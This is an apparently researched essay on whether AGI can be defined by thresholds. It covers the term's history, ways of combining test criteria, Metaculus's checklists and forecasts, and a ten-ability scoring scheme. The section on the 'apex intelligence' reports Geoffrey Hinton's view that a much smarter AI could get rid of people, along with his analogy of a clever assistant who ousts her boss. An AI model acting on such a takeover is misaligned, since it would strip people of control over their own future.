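# Whether AGI can be defined by a set of thresholds, and what it would mean for humans not to be the most intelligent agents on Earth

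## What it would take for AGI to be a coherent target

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed humans across the great majority of cognitive tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives roughly this definition in its short survey *AGI* and notes that definitions vary. Those it collects range from replacing human brains in industry and war to earning $100 billion in profit. Several AI companies say they intend to build AGI, so it matters whether the term refers to one thing that they could succeed or fail at building.

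### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of the term is in Gubrud's 1997 conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which he warned that self-replicating molecular factories and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could set off a new arms race. He defined the term practically, as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They had to be able to run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, but did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He also thought that AI would probably develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence, which fits poorly with treating AGI as a finish line.

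The term was invented again around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for ideas, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

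Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people adopted the term "AGI" to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. It suited researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everybody else. The term's meaning has since narrowed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots still struggled with doorknobs, and Mitchell says common definitions dropped physical tasks, until AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

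The word "general" is also disputed. Goertzel liked it partly because it recalls the general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, but he concedes that no real intelligence is totally general. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because different problems call for different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds the theorem that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. This rules out a machine that is best at everything, but one system can still be more general than another, which is all Goertzel claims.

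### Why people want a finish line

Laboratories want AGI to be a coherent target because they have promised to reach it. OpenAI's charter, for instance, commits the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity, so OpenAI had to define AGI there, roughly as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Forecasters want a definition of AGI because they need a specific event to predict. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show how much forecasts depend on the event chosen in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND that language models drafted and people checked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, two events that many readers would take for the same one. Even within one definition, framing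 the question differently moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. A shared definition would not end the argument, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with the same definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Lawyers needed a definite threshold for AGI because money depended on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to pay its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies' terms on AGI then changed. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a later agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, according to Microsoft (2025), the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that their revenue-sharing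 deal would run until the panel did so. They seem to have given up on tying payments to AGI the following April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls vendors' definitions political instruments. The history of the contract makes that easy to believe, but it does not show that any of the definitions is wrong. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) reasonably argues that an author's profiting from a particular verdict counts against using their criterion as a public standard but does not make the criterion false.

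### Two ways to combine criteria

Many attempts to define where AGI begins use a threshold definition, under which a system counts as AGI once it reaches stated scores on stated criteria. Someone then has to decide how to combine the scores.

A driving test uses an all-must-pass rule, so a candidate who runs a red light fails however well she parks. Degree results are averaged, so a brilliant mark in statistics can make up for a weak one in history. Both rules suit their purposes, since other road users need every driver to stop at red lights, while an employer reading a degree result wants a rough idea of overall ability.

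For people, the choice of rule often matters less than one might expect, because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. But AI systems are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes systems that cannot keep learning after training and so have to take in the context again in every interaction. It also warns that strengths in one area can compensate for weaknesses in another, making a system look more general than it is.

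Some invented scores out of 100 show what jaggedness does to the two rules.

| | Writing code | Answering medical questions | Remembering last week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 90 | 40 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System C | 65 | 70 | 60 |

If AGI requires at least 60 on everything, B and C pass and A fails. If it instead requires an average of 72, A passes with 75, while B (70) and C (65) fail. All three results change even though the scores stay the same. The ranking also depends on the weights. A beats B on a plain average, but B comes out ahead if memory counts for more than about 43% of the total and the rest is split evenly.

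B is at least as good as C on every criterion and better on two, so no choice of weights can rank C above B. In any other pair, each system is better at something, so judges who weight the criteria differently can disagree about which ranks first. If we rank only the pairs that all judges must agree on, we get what mathematicians call a partial order, which leaves some pairs, such as A and B, unranked.

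A cleverer rule will not generally fix the comparison, at least if it uses only each criterion's ranking of the systems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more things to rank, no rule can always give a complete and consistent overall ranking while meeting three mild conditions: if every criterion puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too; the ranking of X against Y does not depend on how any other system does; and no single criterion decides everything. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), on comparing optimisation algorithms, notes that established benchmarks usually aim for one overall ranking anyway, and that the choice of method is subjective.

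In practice, a majority vote among the criteria sometimes gives a consistent order. It does so when the systems can be lined up so that each criterion favours one point on the line and ranks systems lower the further they lie to either side of it. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that this pattern, called single-peakedness, held throughout in 1,426 of 3,486 evaluation settings, about 41%. Averaging actual scores also avoids Arrow's theorem, since scores carry more information than ranks. But an average makes sense only if a point on one test is equivalent to a definite number of points on another. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* considers the case where the criteria do not even share a type of scale.

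### Vague or incoherent

A word can be useful despite this. Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill, to use D'Ambrosio and Hedden's example, also depends on how they do in several respects, and people talk about health every day without much confusion.

Many useful words are vague, with blurred boundaries but clear central cases. Nobody can say which grain turns some sand into a heap, or on which day a teenager becomes an adult, which is why the law sets an age of majority. Still, everyone agrees that adding grains brings the sand closer to being a heap, and that a forty-year-old is an adult and a four-year-old is not.

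Incoherence is a worse fault than a fuzzy or misplaced threshold, because moving the threshold or admitting that it is fuzzy does not fix it. A term is incoherent when its criteria conflict and its meaning does not determine which should take priority. People who understand such a term and have all the facts still disagree about central cases.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is incoherent because humans differ enormously and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to add abilities up, and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. These gaps don't prove incoherence, since "healthy" has no official list of tests either and is still a coherent term. But somebody has to fill them in, and whether a system counts as human-level may depend on how they do it.

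Aguilera Briones tested this on the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim. It was not supported by definitions based on a ladder of capability levels, a profile of human mental abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts deserve little weight today. The explanation for why they differed has held up better, which is that the definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rough estimates of the same one.

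Defining AGI as a system that outperforms humans at every task, as in the survey question with the 2047 median, avoids much of this problem. Nobody has to decide how much each task counts, and a jagged profile matters only until the system's weakest ability exceeds human level. The definition still has to specify which humans. A system would also probably be far beyond human level at most things by the time it qualified, so the definition would mark the end of the transition and miss most of what happened along the way.

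### Four questions to put to a definition

Whether a definition of AGI is vague or incoherent has to be checked case by case. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Would competent judges agree on whether a system meets the definition?
2. Do its criteria indicate one property?
3. Does the verdict survive small changes in the weights, the comparison group or the test conditions?
4. Does crossing the line predict anything that matters?

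A driving test does reasonably well on all of them. Two examiners will usually agree, every item is relevant to safe driving, a slightly stricter pass mark changes the result for only a few candidates, and people who pass are presumably safer on the road than people who fail. The $100 billion profit test is more mixed. Accountants could more or less agree on whether it had been met, which is no doubt why it appealed to people drafting a contract. But profit depends on prices, rivals and customers as well as on what a system can do, so one of two equally able systems could pass while the other failed.

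The criteria for AGI may not indicate a single property, even though a few tests can stand in for many in humans. Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam because a machine with a lawyer's score may not be able to do the other things that a person with that score could do. A separate check is whether the verdict stays the same across reasonable choices of comparison group, such as typical adults, skilled adults or top professionals, and of test conditions, including how much time a system gets and what tools it can use. If a system passes under one reasonable choice and fails under another, the verdict depends at least as much on the choice as on the system.

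### The apex intelligence

Much of the interest in AGI comes from what might follow it. One worry is that humans would no longer be the "apex intelligence", the most intelligent kind of agent on Earth. Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist nicknamed the "godfather of AI", partly for his long advocacy of neural networks. In a June 2025 podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the apex intelligence should "ask a chicken".

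Humans can be called the most intelligent agents on Earth only if agents can be ranked by intelligence. Ranking humans above chickens is fairly safe, since humans are better at nearly every mental task and the weight given to each task hardly matters. It is much less safe to rank humans against an AI system with uneven abilities. There could be a long period in which neither is the most intelligent, because each is still clearly better at something.

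Hinton's chicken is badly off because humans decide what happens to it, as well as because of its low intelligence. Dominance is this power to decide outcomes against the wishes of others, and the most able party does not always have it. Hinton gave two examples on The Diary Of A CEO. A mother is smarter than her baby, but the baby is in control because she cannot bear to hear it cry. A dim chief executive does well with a very clever assistant who makes his ideas work, unless she starts to wonder why the company needs him. Hinton believes that people could not stop a much smarter AI from getting rid of them if it wanted to, but this is a claim about the consequences of ability, which a high score on an ability test is not enough to establish.

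## Metaculus's checklists, where every test must be passed

Metaculus is a forecasting site that pools its users' predictions into a community forecast. Two of its questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), ask when AGI will arrive. The site can score forecasts only if somebody can tell when the event has happened, so each question lists four tests, all of which a system must pass.

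Anthony (2020) opened the weaker question in January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used nearly the same list to define AGI, without the qualifier "weakly". It described AGI as hard to define precisely and the list as arguably a lower bar than a separate question about human-machine parity.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
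|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Questions | At least 90% on Winograd-type questions | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question set covering 57 subjects |
| Problems | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam pages | At least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, on the first attempt |
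| Action | Learn the game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The SAT is an American university entrance exam. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari game. It is hard for learning programs because a player must do many things right before scoring any points.

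The two lists compare AI with different groups of people. Metaculus describes the weaker tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. The harder tests need only be possible for some humans, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder list's question on the prediction market Manifold. The harder list also includes a physical task, which most later definitions of AGI omit.

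On both lists, a "single unified software system" has to pass every test. Metaculus explains that the system should be able to, for example, talk through its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game. This requirement excludes four specialised programs joined together, but not one network trained on exactly these four tasks, even if the training made it no better at anything else.

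The clause also affects how to count passes, because different systems may pass different tests. A unified system that passes all four cannot arrive before each test has been passed at least once, and it may arrive later.

### How much of the weaker list systems have passed

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, posted that AI models had passed three of the four weaker tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he wrote that GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 an equivalent of the Loebner test, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News adds that independent confirmation varies by test. Because Mollick credits each pass to a different model, his post doesn't show that any single system has passed all three.

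The Winograd claim is probably right about current systems but wrong about GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored just under 90% on the original Winograd questions and under 80% on Winogrande, the larger set that Metaculus gives as an example. GPT-4 came close to 90% on Winogrande in 2023, and a leading model of 2026 would very likely reach it.

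The SAT claim is stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a score of 700 out of 800 in mathematics, above the 2016 75th percentile of 600. The conditions were a little easier than Metaculus's, because OpenAI supplied images only for questions that needed them. The early version of the list also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but outsiders could hardly have checked this, and Metaculus later dropped the limit. None of this matters much now that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

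The Turing test is the part of the tally most open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the format of the contest's 2018 finals. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The chatbot Mitsuku, which won the lesser bronze medal that year, was nowhere near that standard. The organisers held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it, so no system can now win the prize. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "ambiguous".

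*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for GPT-4.5. The judges, who were undergraduates and paid online participants, chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, the figure was 36%. So the model could easily fool half of these judges, but only when playing a role and in chats a fifth as long as a Loebner round.

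Metaculus's administrators have said they read the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts show past judges asking the chatbots Winograd questions. On that reading, a five-minute test with students does not settle whether the criterion has been met. However, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the organisers of the first Loebner contest recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science".

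The choice of judges matters because an informed judge can look for a weak point and keep testing it. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one commenter suggested playing board games over text, which GPT-4 did poorly. A system can also reveal that it is a machine by answering too well. Steve Worswick, who built the chatbot Mitsuku, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea", so a program that gives the exact figure looks less human. A developer can presumably train a system to avoid this, but an ordinary assistant without that training would fail even if it were just as intelligent.

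Forecasters do not seem to have shared the administrators' reading. In October 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. In August 2025, the median for the whole weaker list was April 2027. A system cannot pass all four tests before it passes one of them, so the 2027 date makes sense only if most forecasters expected an easier Turing test. However, the two groups of forecasters were different, with 175 people on one question and almost 1,700 on the other.

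The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that sought out unfamiliar screens and sometimes found all 24 rooms. It trained on roughly two billion frames or more, while the test's limit of 100 hours of play allows about 22 million. It also could do nothing except play the game. Without the time limit and the unified clause, the program would have passed this last unmet test in 2018.

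### Why the forecasts moved later

In the 11 months after August 2025, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though systems improved sharply. According to Blockchain.News, Mollick pointed out in March 2026 that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. By October 2026, however, Metaculus showed much earlier dates for both lists.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
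|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Much of the move to August 2028 may have happened simply because time passed. In August 2025 Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three quarters before 5 June 2030. Suppose a forecaster kept this distribution and, once January had passed with no qualifying system, only ruled out the dates that had gone by. The new median would be the date that originally had 62.5% of the probability before it, which is somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030, probably in the second half of 2028. Ruling out the months up to July as well would make it later still. The August 2028 median therefore doesn't show that forecasters had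 grown more pessimistic, and they may even have become slightly more optimistic.

During 2025, the median date for the general AI question moved back by three years. The same arithmetic cannot explain this, because in February Metaculus forecasters had put only a quarter of their probability before October 2026, so little of their total probability had been ruled out by the autumn. The Atari game cannot explain it either, since it is not on that question's list. Either people changed their minds or different people were forecasting.

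The drop in both medians between July and October 2026 also reflects a real change in forecasters' views. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, which may well be why, though we can't tell from the medians alone.

### A test that nobody tries to pass

It is still odd that the weaker question remains open. One explanation is that nobody has seriously tried to meet the Atari criterion with a general system. A laboratory gains little from doing well at a 1984 game. A commenter in *Is weakly general AI already possible* suggested that, if a qualifying system was already possible, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when somebody would find it worthwhile to build one. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which describes tests of an OpenAI agent on games, guesses that a developer could probably get through Montezuma's Revenge by adapting existing game-playing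 systems.

Some forecasts fit this explanation. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median date of April 2026 for a system that could learn the game in under 30 minutes, a far tighter limit than 100 hours. There were only 62 of them, but they apparently expected AI to learn the game soon. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on Manifold, one trader bet against weak AGI specifically because of the game and the unified clause.

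There could also be a real gap in ability, because the game requires well-timed jumps and language models tend to act slowly. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's run through Portal, a 3D puzzle game, that took 3,336 tool calls, an average of about one every 26 seconds. That is far too slow to dodge skulls unless the game pauses between moves. The criterion may allow pauses, since it refers to the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, but someone would have to decide whether it does.

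Still, it has become harder to believe that the gap is real. A system that can complete Portal can evidently find its way through a long series of rooms and remember a plan, although the run does not show that the same model would learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen within the time limit. The question is most likely still open because of a mixture of neglect and strict wording, with the Turing test as much of an obstacle as the game.

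Because a system must pass all four tests, no system can meet the definition if nobody runs one of them, however much systems improve elsewhere. If the tests counted equally in an average, a system would lose at most a quarter of the marks for the missing one. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether anyone chooses to run every test, which has little to do with how intelligent the systems are.

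### What passing would establish

People can settle bets with these lists. Metaculus wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, and a rough list with a resolution procedure is more useful to a forecaster than a better definition that nobody can apply. Metaculus also deliberately chose tests that differ from one another. A system that could hold a conversation, work out what pronouns refer to, do school mathematics and learn an unfamiliar game could probably do many other things, provided nobody had trained it specifically for the list.

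That proviso is the weak point, because a developer could train a model to pass these tests and do little else. The tests also don't obviously indicate a single property, since the game measures how quickly a system learns and the Turing test measures how well it imitates a person. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that even the harder list would admit a system its author would not call AGI, though only a handful of people had traded on it.

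Competent judges should agree about most of the test scores, but they already disagree about the Turing test, and small changes to it could reverse the verdict. In the early version of the question, its author and two AI experts he chooses settle any dispute by majority vote. This guarantees an answer, but two sensible panels could reach different ones.

Metaculus forecasters also predict how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. The median is 28 months, and the middle half of the forecast runs from about 8 months to almost ten years. Forecasters evidently think the milestone has some predictive value, but not much for how soon the consequences would follow. It would have even less if the last test were passed because a hobbyist spent a few weekends getting an existing model to play an old Atari game.

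## A score built from ten human abilities

Metaculus chose varied tests but had no theory of which abilities make up intelligence. Psychologists have such a theory for people, and in October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors used it to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for them, so the definition has support from people who disagree about much else.

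### The theory behind the score

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory classifies human mental abilities. Researchers gave many people many different tests and looked at which scores rose and fell together. People who are good at one kind of number puzzle, for instance, tend to be good at other kinds, so those puzzles probably draw on a shared ability. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to infer a small number of such abilities from the correlations among many test scores.

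*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes the theory's three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow skills, such as remembering which name goes with which face. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top level is the general factor, which is more closely tied to some broad abilities than to others. The theory draws on over a century of factor analysis, and since the late 1990s publishers have used it to revise almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests. Hendrycks and his co-authors, one of whom helped to develop the theory, call it the best-validated model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to its critics.

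Nobody designed the theory to assess AI, which counts in its favour. But someone still had to choose how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and what score to require, as Aguilera Briones points out, and those choices need separate justification.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* covers ten broad abilities and gives each the same weight. It leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch. The last two columns show how many points out of ten GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned for each ability.

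| Ability | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top grades in American school exams in science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a long manual, write an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from simple sums to multivariate calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
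| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick two days after first seeing it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil in a minute, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate shapes mentally, spot physically impossible videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
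| Speed | React to a signal, draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some human tests can be given to AI models almost unchanged. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning, the candidate picks the shape that completes a pattern. Hendrycks and his co-authors keep two private sets of these puzzles and give each set once as pictures and once as descriptions in words. In each format, a model gets no points if it scores below the 50th percentile of a human population, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th.

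For other abilities, the paper uses existing AI benchmarks with a pass mark, such as 85% on a test of physical common sense. It usually treats passing a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, and it recommends rephrasing questions in case a developer has trained a model on them. The score is based on a list of tasks that anyone can grade by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so it should stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions.

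The marking is coarse, however. A model earns two points for visual perception if it is good at one of five tasks and four points if it is good at all five, so improving from one task to four earns nothing more. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, but Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper that set out the score, and the writer Laura Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that it got 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark, against 43.8% for the earlier GPT-4o and an average of 88.9% for people. A model can therefore have most of an ability and still score zero because it fell short of the pass mark.

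### A model that forgets everything

Much of the rise from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 came from vision and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero in both, although OpenAI had given it images for some exam questions. GPT-5 could process images and sound, and it also gained six points in mathematics and seven in reasoning.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. The test must take place in a new session, with external tools such as web search switched off, and often after "48 hours' worth of experiences". A tester might introduce several fictional people and ask two days later which one is the botanist, or teach the model a cipher and later ask for it by name. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so nothing GPT-5 learned in one session carried over to the next.

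Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close every other gap. In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

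The project's website lists scores only for these two models, which are now old, so the evidence about later ones is indirect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it had the highest accuracy yet on a test of factual knowledge but made things up more than the best of its rivals, so points for retrieval may have remained hard to get. The best systems of late 2026 would very likely score well above 57%, but how far above depends mostly on memory.

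### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its average is 90, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

Both answers are flawed, as a few other values for the tenth ability show. The last column gives the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. A weak ability lowers this mean even more.

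| Score on the tenth ability | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

The average rises only slightly when the system gains an ability it completely lacked, while the geometric mean rises too sharply. If the other nine abilities score 100, raising the tenth from 0 to 1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 63, and the remaining 99 points add only 37.

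Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires enough of every essential ability, and that an average lets strengths hide a missing one. He uses a formula, the generalised mean, that includes all three of these means as special cases:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. The value of p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and equals the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Requiring the lowest score to reach 60 is the same as requiring every score to reach 60, so lowering p moves the test from judging the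 average toward requiring a pass on all ten abilities.

The system with nine perfect scores and a zero gets an overall score of 100 × 0.9^(1/p) when p is above 0. That is 90 when p is 1, 81 when p is 0.5 and 35 when p is 0.1.

Fourati also wanted a single number that did not depend on any one choice of p, so he averaged the results over all values from −1 to 1. He started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, presumably from an earlier version of the scores.

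| p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Combined, −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, since it scored 0 for memory storage. It is 16 only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny constant to keep the formula from breaking down. A constant a thousand times smaller would have halved the result to 8. The combined score is less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22 with a true zero. But it depends heavily on the range of p over which it is averaged. Averaging from 0 to 1 would nearly double it, because values of p below 0 contribute almost nothing.

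Fourati supports the combined score by noting that it is close to results on some difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's combined score of 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% and 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence because the people who write a benchmark decide how hard to make it, so percentages on different tests need not match.

A deeper problem with strict means is that they depend on how finely the abilities are divided. Reynolds notes that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has a broad factor covering both storage and retrieval. If we merge the two, GPT-5 scores 20% on memory as a whole. Its average over the nine remaining abilities changes only modestly, to 61, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54. Dividing abilities further has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning but failed one part of it, a card-sorting test in which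 the rule changes without warning. Fourati's weighted geometric mean of the parts is 19%, and he concludes that the original scores are inflated. But any system, and probably any person, would score zero somewhere if testers divided the abilities finely enough.

### Whether one weak part limits the whole

*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest component. Hendrycks and his co-authors plainly don't take this literally. If they did, the right measure would be the lowest ability, and GPT-5 would score 0. But they do warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

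The weakest-component view is too strong. Doctors have described patients who could form almost no new memories after brain surgery or illness but still scored normally on intelligence tests. These patients could not live independently, but few of us would say they had lost their general intelligence. How much a missing ability matters depends on the job. A person needs to remember last week to run a three-month project, but not to answer a single mathematics question.

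Publishing the profile therefore seems better than arguing over p. An employer could see from it that GPT-5 can do the mathematics but will not remember the project, which neither 57% nor 24% would show. However, deciding whether a system is AGI still requires a pass mark.

If the pass mark is 100%, the choice of p and the weights doesn't affect the result, because a system can average 100 only by scoring 100 on everything. Although the definition looks like an averaging rule, read strictly it requires full marks on every ability, which is also how Aguilera Briones reads it. The choice of mean matters again if the pass mark is lower. Under Khoja's 95%, a system could pass with half marks for one ability, but not with zero.

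### Human abilities in a machine

The ten abilities come from patterns in human test scores, which may not hold in machines. Mitchell made the same objection to giving machines the bar exam. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics but cannot remember a sentence for two days, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, and say they weight all ten abilities equally because nobody knows which matter most in an AI system. But the objection applies to the list of abilities as well as to the weights. Psychologists arrived at these abilities by studying which test scores correlate in people. If scores correlate differently in machines, a list based on machine results might have four entries or thirty, and might divide memory and reasoning in unfamiliar ways.

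*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human tests. Using that research is an improvement, though it describes only human abilities. The ten abilities make a good checklist for whether a machine can do what an educated person can do. But passing is not evidence that the machine's abilities have the same underlying structure as a person's, or that it will do well at something the checklist omits.

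Reynolds objects to weighting all the abilities equally. He argues that equal weighting is itself a strong claim and that human data offer a better starting point. He suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability is tied to the general factor of intelligence in people. His illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed. With his full set of weights, GPT-4 would score 30% and GPT-5 would score 64%.

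Reynolds's weights would worsen the problem he complains about. He thinks equal weights give too high a score to a system that cannot retain anything, because it lacks something essential to intelligence. But under his weights, such a system would lose only 7 points for this instead of 10.

He relies on further tests to catch the problem. Biologists often think of a species as a cluster of traits that occur together because something, such as shared ancestry, keeps them together. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is a cluster of this kind, so a tester should also check whether the abilities last. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score was not a reliable measure of its ability. He proposes measuring whether a model retains what it has learned across sessions, whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts, and whether its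 pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when conditions change. The last test uses the correlation between the old and new profiles, so a model whose scores all fell by half would still get full marks for stability. The retention test is the most useful of the three, but the storage tests already measure nearly the same thing.

### Whether workarounds should count

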